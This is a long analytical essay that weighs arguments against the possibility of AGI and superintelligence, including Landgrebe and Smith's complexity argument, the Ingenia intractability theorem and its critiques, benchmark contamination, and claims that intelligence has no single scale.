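The last point is correct and matters to anyone who relies on such systems, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that a system will fail. Newton worked out the law of gravity from the motions of the planets and the Moon. Engineers later used it to steer spacecraft, which were unlike anything in his data, and this worked because the law still held. Similarly, whether a learning system copes with new conditions depends on whether it has learned something that remains true in them.

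Non-ergodicity also does not imply that future data will differ from past data in a way that matters for learning. In Peters's gamble, the odds are the same in every round. A program that watched a thousand rounds would learn that wins and losses are about equally common, and this would still be true of the next thousand. To conclude from non-ergodicity that machine learning fails, Landgrebe and Smith must also claim that the rules keep changing in ways that nothing learned earlier helps with.

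Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a large enough network of a simple kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They add that it concerns a fixed function, whereas the right response to a situation may change over time. They are right that the theorem does not prove AGI possible, but this does not show that AGI is impossible.

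### Could a computer simulate a brain?

A more ambitious reply starts from physics. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person could work out by following instructions. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version of it, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument for AGI that others have built on this principle:

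1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its behavior follows physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the starting state of an isolated system and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy, determine how it changes.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes to any desired precision.

If so, nothing in principle prevents a computer from doing what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers.

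Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about nature, so an argument based on it does not prove that AGI is possible. To turn this into a case for impossibility, though, Landgrebe and Smith would need a process in the brain that no computer can simulate. They do not propose one, and they describe their own view as a strict form of materialism.

Their main answer is that a simulation would need the Hamiltonian and initial state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or any way to make the measurements. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle. It is much weaker against a simulation that leaves out most of the physical detail, as engineers do when they simulate a computer chip without tracking its electrons.

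They also say that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. But no human brain predicts its environment in that sense either. If a simulated brain received input from cameras and microphones and responded to it as well as a person would, it would meet their definition of AGI.

In their second answer, Landgrebe and Smith concede that the behavior of a complex system may be computable once someone knows the equations and the starting conditions. They write that simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". In their view, a suitable program may exist, but nobody will be able to find it. The halting problem is different because no program that solves it exists.

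In the terms used here, this is a claim that AGI is infeasible. The book had made the stronger claim that AGI lies beyond what a machine can achieve "even in principle". Landgrebe and Smith would probably answer that the obstacle is permanent, which is enough to support their title. They doubt that the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole, even with algorithms that fit huge models to data. But that is a conjecture about human abilities, not a theorem, so progress in AI is evidence against it. AI systems have also helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which makes it less safe to assume that no one will discover mathematics beyond the reach of unaided humans.

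### Rapaport's reply

The computer scientist William Rapaport noticed the gap between these two claims in the first edition. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "complex systems cannot be modeled". It may mean that no known mathematical method can model them, or that no possible method could. Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs the second meaning, but the book's evidence supports at most the first.

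Landgrebe and Smith mostly go through existing methods one by one and explain why each falls short, whereas Turing's proof about the halting problem covers every program, including those nobody has thought of. On future methods, they say that a solution would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus, and that distinguished physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had concluded that no such discovery would come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He adds that early hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus, but their descendants invented it.

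The book does have one short argument that would cover all future methods. Landgrebe and Smith argue that whatever runs on a computer is a logic system, so a computer can only model logic systems. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it represents; a map of a river does not have to be wet. He also mentions the Game of Life, in which a few trivial, fixed rules turn squares on a grid on or off. Often the only way to learn what a pattern will do is to run the program. A machine that follows fixed rules can therefore behave in ways that are very hard to foresee.

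Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI does not require a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars would need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, and Rapaport suggests counting serious accidents instead. A car that had fewer than people do would be good enough, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind. He also argues that partial models are unavoidable and useful, because every model leaves things out and an agent that tried to take everything into account would never act.

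They rejected this description of their view in a reply to their critics. They said their argument does not assume that only a perfect emulation would do, because nobody can model intelligence at any level of exactness. They added that nobody understands even how a parrot looking for food deals with a new situation. Rapaport had asked what turbulence, one of the book's main examples, has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith answered that the blood flow supplying the neurons is turbulent and that the brain's electrical activity has similar features.

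This makes their claim stronger and easier to test. If even rough models of intelligent behavior are impossible, computers should be unable to hold a sensible conversation, for example, and Landgrebe and Smith drew that conclusion in their book. They called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI and, in a passage Rapaport quotes, said that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Rapaport thinks that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, although he denies that it understands what it is saying. It is debatable whether ChatGPT has mastered language, but the prediction about data was far too pessimistic. By 2026 Landgrebe and Smith themselves described language models as "very effective and efficient" for software engineering, provided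 that people review the output carefully.

The details of turbulent blood flow differ between any two people's brains, yet both people can follow the same argument or learn the same language. It is therefore hard to see why a machine would have to reproduce those details to do the same. Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something that turbulence contributes to thinking and that a computer could not approximate.

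### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

Step 2 is the claim that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to engineer AGI. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation in a looser sense, which only has to produce the same results. Human abilities vary a good deal, so an AGI would only have to perform somewhere within the human range, by any method. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues, correctly, that no ladder is long enough to reach the Moon but wrongly assumes that a ladder is the only way to get there, when people went by rocket.

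Simon makes a related point about hurricanes. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit a week from now, but meteorologists can build a simulated hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Likewise, it may be impossible to build a program that would make every choice a particular person will make, but an AGI does not have to be a replica of anyone. Simon also draws a comparison with the drum machines of the 1980s, which musicians used to make music even though the machines could not reproduce all the subtle timing of a human drummer.

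Step 3 is doubtful as well, because engineers often build things they cannot fully model. Rapaport notes that steam engines are among the book's own examples of systems that resist mathematical analysis. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them. Similarly, developers wrote the training procedure for today's language models without first writing down a model of conversation or copying a brain.

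Landgrebe and Smith consider alternatives to emulation in the book but reject them. They accept that a program can surpass people without copying them in a game like Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo found new strategies by playing against itself, but they think this works only in narrow settings with fixed rules. They may be right, but this is a claim about how far current methods extend, and no theorem supports it. Step 2 is even harder to defend for superintelligence than for AGI, because there is less reason for a system meant to outperform people to work the way they do.

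### How people cope with change

People live in the same changing world that is supposed to make machine learning fail. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can still respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

That description leaves out much of the preparation. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and every adult has spent a childhood learning. All that experience is finite and comes from the past, just like a computer's training data. People still cope when the world changes, so a finite physical system can learn enough from limited experience to manage in a complex world. People also need far less text than language models do to learn a language. This counts against current methods, but it shows that better ones are physically possible.

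Simon adds that people do not cope as well as the argument suggests. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street on a given afternoon a month from now, so a traveler packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People get by on rules of thumb that usually work, and a computer can follow rules of thumb too. If coping means responding as well as someone with an adequate model of the weather or the market, people cannot do it. If it means getting by on rules of thumb, Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that it requires a model that computers cannot have.

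Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never made the argument Simon was criticizing, and agreed that it was flawed. They hold that the brain copes because it is itself a complex system, whereas a computer is a logic system. But complexity alone does not produce intelligence. A hurricane, for example, is complex and chaotic but does not solve problems.

### Test scores and leaked answers

The other common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that AI systems keep getting better at benchmarks that test reasoning and expert knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith answer that many of these benchmarks are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had checked, and the best models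 eventually solved about 80% of them.

OpenAI stopped using this benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that the benchmark had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had entered the models' training data. Landgrebe and Smith report that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. A high score might therefore partly reflect recall.

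OpenAI also had at least six experienced engineers look at each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model found hard. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Contamination inflated the scores but bad tests lowered them, so the audit does not show that the models were weaker than their scores suggested.

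Landgrebe and Smith then cite a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored about 23% when it came out. They sensibly warn that part of the drop reflects longer and more difficult tasks. But the figure was out of date when they published it in October 2026. OpenAI reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise is not conclusive either, since the tasks come from public code and OpenAI has since begun looking for flaws in this benchmark too.

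Their general explanation is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Companies have strong reasons to raise their models' scores and can do so without making the models more capable. The criticism is fair, but Landgrebe and Smith admit that it does not establish their thesis. A faulty test of coding ability cannot show that the ability is missing, let alone that no machine will ever have it.

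Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests would show machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training material if developers could not train on the test data and examiners kept replacing it. The AI proofs of 2026 count against this. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, there was no earlier proof to leak into the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules, so it does not test whether a machine can handle the open-ended situations they have in mind.

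Ordinary work is a fairer test of that, and AI does less well on it. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from private code licensed from other businesses. The tasks include fixing billing and calculating taxes, and neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. The best system, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 working through Anthropic's coding tool, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. There were only ten tasks, so the figure is rough. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

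These results support Landgrebe and Smith's view that high scores on public tests can overstate what AI can do in a real job. They do not fit the stronger prediction that AI cannot handle anything absent from its training data. Such a system should have failed almost every time on private code, but the best system tested succeeded in more than a third of its attempts. If scores on private tests level off far below human performance and stay there through many generations of models, that would be evidence that AGI is infeasible with these methods.

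## Van Rooij and colleagues: the claim that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody will ever find a mathematical description of human intelligence that a computer could run. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a program for human thought exists. They claim to prove that finding it by training a machine on human behavior is intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. If the proof worked, it would apply to future methods as well as present ones, which Landgrebe and Smith's survey of existing methods could not do.

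The argument concerns AGI, meaning human-level AI that can apply any belief to any new problem. A person, for example, can play chess, wonder why the opponent left the room angrily, and later use the scene in a novel. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They accept that such a system is possible in principle, so their claim is about feasibility.

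### Explaining a mind and building one

Van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, or at least that scientists can understand it as one. They reject what they call "makeism", the view that engineers can build cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that explaining cognition requires building it. Computationalism does not imply any of this. To illustrate that something possible in principle may not be possible in practice, the paper quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

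The theory of computation can help explain the mind even if nobody builds one. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people plan their errands by comparing every possible order. Fifteen errands have about 1.3 trillion orders, too many for anyone to compare, so the psychologist can tell that the proposal must be wrong without building a planner. Conversely, a machine that predicts behavior may explain nothing. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later article by van Rooij and Guest, gives the example of tide tables, which sailors could use long before anyone knew that the Moon's gravity causes the tides.

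These are good reasons to doubt that a successful AI would explain how people think, but the case for doubting that engineers could build one depends on the proof alone.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI under nearly ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behavior as she has time for, and they contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if her task is intractable, the task must also be intractable for real engineers, who have messier data and fewer methods.

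They call the task AI-by-Learning and define it with these symbols:

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> such strings, and *n* measures how complex the situations are.
- *b* is a behavior, also written as a string of zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. The bars in |*B*| and |*B<sub>s</sub>*| mean the number of behaviors in each set.
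- *D* is the probability distribution from which Ingenia draws pairs of a situation and a behavior. *D<sub>n</sub>* is the distribution for situations of length *n*.
- *A* is the algorithm that she is looking for, and *A*(*s*) is what it does in situation *s*. *L<sub>A</sub>* is a program for *A*, which can be at most *K* symbols long because her computer's memory is limited.
- *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which *A* has to beat chance, and *δ*(*n*) is how likely her method must be to find such an *A*.

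With probability at least *δ*(*n*), her method must produce a program whose algorithm satisfies

Pr<sub>*s*~*D<sub>n</sub>*</sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is the probability that *A* does something a person might do in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behavior chosen at random would also be something a person might do. Both *ε* and *δ* may be tiny, but they must be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed number *d* once *n* is large enough.

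This standard is very low. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviors, and people might show eight of them in any given situation. Random choice then succeeds 0.78% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, Ingenia's program has to succeed only 0.79% of the time. If *δ* is 1/*n*, her method may fail to produce such a program in 99 attempts out of 100.

Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that every candidate program runs quickly, so any difficulty lies in finding the right one.

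### The proof

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each consisting of a string *x* of *n* zeros and ones and a one-digit answer *y*, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of length at most *k* always gives the right answer, or no program of that length, fast or slow, is right with a probability greater than

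1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−*c*</sup></sup>,

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks extremely quickly. With *c* = 1/2 and *n* = 10,000, it is 1/2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>-30</sup>, so such programs do essentially no better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which half of the promise is true.

Perfection and coin-tossing are hard to tell apart because seeing the difference requires the perfect program, which could be any of an enormous number of candidates. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast way to solve it would also solve, quickly, every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many difficult problems in scheduling and logistics. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that the problem has no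 fast solution depends on that assumption.

Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats each string *x* as a situation and each answer *y* as the behavior, and sets *K* equal to *k*. There are two possible behaviors and one is right, so chance is 1/2.
2. She runs her method on the examples and gets a program.
3. She tests the program on new examples. A million of them are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time.
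4. She repeats all this many times, because her method may usually fail, and keeps the best program. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about one in 23,000.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, she concludes that a perfect program exists. Otherwise she concludes that none does.

Her conclusion is almost certainly right. If a perfect program exists, beating chance is possible, and her method will sooner or later produce a program that does. If no short program can noticeably beat chance, neither can any program her method produces. She could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so her method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

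### What exponential costs would mean

Suppose that a learning method needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and runs on a computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest scientific supercomputers. Ordinary text uses eight binary digits for each character, so even very short descriptions of a situation would be too much for it:

| Length of description | *n* | Steps | Time |
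|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters | 40 | 10<sup>12</sup> | a millionth of a second |
| 10 characters | 80 | 10<sup>24</sup> | two weeks |
| 15 characters | 120 | 10<sup>36</sup> | 42 billion years |
| 20 characters | 160 | 10<sup>48</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> years |

The Sun will last about another five billion years. A computer a million times faster could handle only two or three more characters. If the method needed *n*<sup>3</sup> steps instead, 20 characters would take about four million steps, which any phone can do in a fraction of a second.

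Van Rooij and Guest make a similar comparison in their 2026 article, writing that "sooner will the sun die out" than people will create AGI through machine learning. The theorem does not support this, even if it applies to human behavior. It implies only that the computation required eventually grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, and it does not give the amount required at any particular size. For example, 1.001<sup>*n*</sup> steps also grows faster than any fixed power, but for a text of 1,250 characters (*n* = 10,000) it is only about 22,000 steps. To compare machine learning with the life of the Sun, van Rooij and Guest would need to estimate the computation required for situations of realistic length.

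### Arbitrary data and human data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a more basic problem with the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, the letter *D* means the distribution of human behavior, but in the proof it can mean almost any distribution.

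The difference matters in step 1, where Ingenia treats the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance as situations and behaviors. Those strings don't have to be related to people. Suppose her method learns human behavior very well but fails on most other data. Then it does not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there is no contradiction and the method may exist.

The proof is valid if Ingenia's method has to work "regardless of the distribution", a phrase that Guerzhoy quotes from the paper's appendix. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions cannot be learned in practice. The comparison with real engineers also fails, because Ingenia was supposed to have an easier task than they do, and learning every pattern is much harder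 than learning only human behavior.

A problem can be hard in general even though important special cases are easy. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be true together. For example, the host of a party might have the conditions "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob and Carl must not both come". If no condition mentions more than two people, the problem is easy. Leaving Ann out means inviting Bob, which means leaving Carl out, and a program can quickly follow such chains until it finds a contradiction or nothing more follows. If conditions may mention three people, as in "Ann, Bob or Carl must come", leaving Ann out still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply. That version is NP-hard, and so is SAT in general. Likewise, a proof that learning is hard in general does not show whether learning human behavior is hard.

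Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out machine learning that already works. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. If we replace "human behavior" with "the correct labels for ImageNet pictures" throughout the argument, the same mathematics implies that no fast method can learn to label the pictures even slightly better than chance. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that picked the right label out of 1,000 about 60% of the time, when chance was 0.1%.

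Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet is one fixed task, whereas their theorem concerns situations of ever greater complexity. But one could also define the labeling task for pictures of any size, and the proof would still work, because it relies only on properties that human behavior shares with picture labels.

They could also point out that the theorem does not cover every distribution. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy 2026) describes the theorem as showing that some functions are unlearnable even though a computer can generate examples of them quickly. If human thought is a fast computation, human behavior belongs to this narrower class. But the class also includes the output of a good cipher, which a computer can produce quickly but cryptographers design so that nobody can learn to predict it. Human behavior has far more structure than a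 cipher's output. For example, a person who is asked the way to the station will usually talk about streets.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The hard cases of an NP-hard problem may be rare or artificial. SAT solvers routinely handle problems with millions of variables from checking computer chips, although they can fail on much smaller problems. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the stronger claim that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human ability, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions.

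This goes too far, because some problems seem to be hard in typical cases too, and modern cryptography depends on that. To apply the theorem to AI, though, van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that learning human behavior is more like breaking a cipher than like solving an ordinary engineering problem.

One could argue that human behavior must include some unlearnable patterns because people can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and paper. Guerzhoy discusses an extreme example, someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. A program couldn't learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, but nobody would call that a failure to learn human-like behavior. People also usually write down the intermediate steps of long procedures, and a procedure may be easy to learn if the training data include those steps. AI-by-Learning also averages over all situations, so if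 encryption makes up one in a million of them, a program could fail at it every time and still pass.

### Inductive bias

Learning from examples always requires assumptions about which patterns are likely. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but infinitely many other rules fit those four numbers and give a different next number. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no bias is best for every possible problem, but some are much better than others for a particular kind of problem.

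Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, a type of neural network for images that checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns, such as edges. If it has learned to recognize a cat's ear on the left of a photograph, it does not have to learn this again for the right. This design greatly reduces the data needed to learn from photographs, because objects look much the same wherever they appear, but it would be useless for data in which every position followed its own rule.

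The right bias might make human behavior learnable even if the general problem is intractable. Children seem to have such a bias, since they learn to behave like people, and a newborn can learn whichever language and customs it grows up with. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, the brain runs a learning method that does this within a few years. The comparison is imperfect, because children also act on the world and see what happens, whereas Ingenia only collects examples. But she can use any method, including one with everything evolution has built into a baby's brain.

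In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if producing beings with human-level language were intractable, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against van Rooij and colleagues' broader statement that there is no way to automate the creation of minds, but it is not a counterexample to the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behavior.

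None of this shows that engineers will find the right bias, and Guerzhoy says that people may never know of a good one for training AGI. He does not claim to have proved that machine learning can produce AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. He does not rule out that someone could repair their proof, but he thinks the obstacles are fundamental.

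A mathematical proof about human-like behavior needs a mathematical definition of it, which nobody has. Even a perfect definition would not be enough if it described only one pattern of behavior. If some fast program reproduces that behavior, there is also a fast "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program. This method is useless to engineers, who do not know the program, but a proof that no fast method exists has to rule it out. A repaired proof would therefore have to show that no single fast method can learn every target in a whole family, such as the behavior of people in every possible culture. That may be false, because children seem able to learn the behavior of whichever culture they grow up in.

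### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to object that AI already works. They answer that any system built in practice is a "decoy", which seems human-like in casual use but turns out to be very different under careful testing. They argue that companies and researchers often mistake "better than the previous system" for "accurate", and that however much AI improves, it will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also say that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building language, perception and reasoning separately, because building the parts and combining them efficiently would be a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

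In the main text of their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim about decoys and cite the theorem as established, without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, has since published his critique. The claim that AI cannot be assembled from separate parts has the same weakness as the theorem, because it assumes that learning human behavior as a whole is intractable.

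The warning about casual testing is still useful. People readily see a mind behind fluent text, and systems that do well on one test often make strange mistakes on another. But such mistakes are poor evidence for the theorem's much stronger prediction that no fast method can beat chance by even a small margin as situations grow more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems do fail to beat chance by such a margin.

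Language models provide a rough test, because their basic training is very close to Ingenia's task. The text so far is the situation, and the next word a person wrote is the behavior. A program that chose at random from 50,000 words would match the person once in 50,000 attempts. Language models do far better, and their predictions generally improve with more preceding text, even though this makes the situation more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, which no finite test can settle, but then the mistakes of today's systems cannot confirm it either.

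They also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must be able to prove that a tractable method exists and that they have it. That demand would be fair if "inevitable" meant mathematically certain, but it is too strict for a forecast. Parents confidently expect a healthy baby to learn to talk, although nobody can write down the method the baby will use or prove that the method is fast. Forecasts about AI deserve less confidence, because people have seen billions of babies grow up but have never seen an AGI being developed.

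### AI that does not imitate people

A repaired proof would show that learning human-like behavior from examples of it is infeasible. This would be a serious problem for the companies that now lead in AI, since their models first learn from vast amounts of human writing. This result would matter less for superintelligence, which does not have to be human-like. Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something that a person might do. If it answered a physics question that no person could answer, the definition would count the answer as a mistake, so a superintelligence could fail to meet the definition because it outperformed people.

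A system can also learn without imitating anyone. When AlphaGo played against itself, it learned from whether it won. A program that looks for mathematical proofs can learn from whether a proof checker accepts them. Neither has to be perfect to do much better than people.

A superintelligence would have to excel in some domains that require understanding people, such as persuasion and political judgment, but even there it would not need to reproduce human behavior. A good negotiator can often tell what the other side wants without being able to predict every sentence they will say.

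The theorem also does not cover attempts to copy the brain directly. Ingenia sees only what people do in different situations, whereas a sufficiently detailed brain scan would contain information about how they produce that behavior. The obstacles to copying a brain are in measurement and neuroscience.

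## Kelly and Schwitzgebel: the claim that intelligence has no single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that there is a human level of intelligence for machines to reach. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions.

Kelly thinks minds can't be ranked on a single scale. He compares the usual picture of intelligence to the ladder of evolution, which puts fish below reptiles and people at the top. Biologists have abandoned that ladder. Bacteria, cockroaches and people are equally evolved, because all descend from ancestors that reproduced successfully for about three billion years. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator does arithmetic better than anyone, but few people would call either smarter than a person.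 No one has a single measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla.

Kelly also predicts that AI systems will surpass people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that superintelligence is ill-defined. If one entity did everything better than people, it would be natural to call it smarter than us, and the prediction makes sense only if that description does. Kelly is therefore making an engineering claim, that nobody will build a machine better than people at everything, as well as a conceptual one.

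### The linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the conceptual claim in more detail. They criticize what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. AI advances along this scale from "narrow AI" through AGI to superintelligence. On this model, the chess computer Deep Blue ranks below people because it could only play chess, even though it beat the world champion.

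Their first objection is that "human level" is a poor reference point for measuring intelligence. It shifts, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until computers mastered it. It is vague, because an overall score depends on how much weight each ability gets, and for any formula, another that is about as plausible gives a very different result. It is also arbitrary, because apes can cope with varied problems too and could serve as the standard instead. People learn languages easily but have a tiny working memory, and a scale based on human abilities favors what people happen to be good at.

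The deeper objection is that general intelligence may not be one thing. Working out where everything is in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is unclear why this ability should be measured on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. IQ is the obvious candidate for a single scale, because psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But this pattern may not hold for machines. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests. That doesn't mean they can do whatever an average person can.

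Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They see no principled way to combine performance across so many goals and environments into one score.

### Strange intelligence

They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, in its behavior or its inner workings, and "strange" to the extent that it differs. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus, like us, has to find food and a mate. AI is stranger than either, so they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

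For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that labels pictures gives it an absurd label. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that a bizarre mistake shows a gap in a system's abilities, but that neither such a mistake nor a brilliant score on one test is good evidence about its other abilities.

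Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrow Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant" system, one that surpasses people in at least one ability but falls short in others. (They note that many autistic people object to the term "savant syndrome", from which the name comes.) Schneider classes chatbots as savants. To match a normal person, a chatbot would have to improve at some things and be "dumbed down" at others. Her wider category of "hyperintelligence" includes both savants and superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call hyperintelligence much more likely than general superintelligence, presumably meaning that savants are more likely, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. But a different architecture only makes a different pattern of scores likely, and AI could still score above humans on every ability.

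### Comparing minds without a scale

Suppose that examiners give three systems scores out of 100 for five abilities:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Vision | Persuasion | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 62 |
| C | 98 | 96 | 95 | 90 | 91 | 94 |

With equal weights, B scores slightly higher than A. If mathematics and programming count double, A scores higher, by about 69 to 59. Neither set of weights is the correct one, so there is no fact about whether A or B is more intelligent overall.

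C beats both on every ability. If the weights are *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>5</sub>, none of them negative, and they add up to 1, then C's lead over A is

3*w*<sub>1</sub> + 6*w*<sub>2</sub> + 65*w*<sub>3</sub> + 50*w*<sub>4</sub> + 46*w*<sub>5</sub>,

which is at least 3 points whatever the weights are. By the same reasoning, C leads B by at least 21. C would also stay ahead if the examiners marked vision more harshly, as long as better performances still got higher scores.

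A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically all domains, and this kind of comparison is enough to check whether a system does. If B's scores are the best that people can achieve, then A is a savant and C is superintelligent, at least in these five abilities.

The computer scientist Ed Felten made the same reply to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on a Princeton University blog. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every major-league center fielder is far better at it than Felten because they are better at each of those skills.

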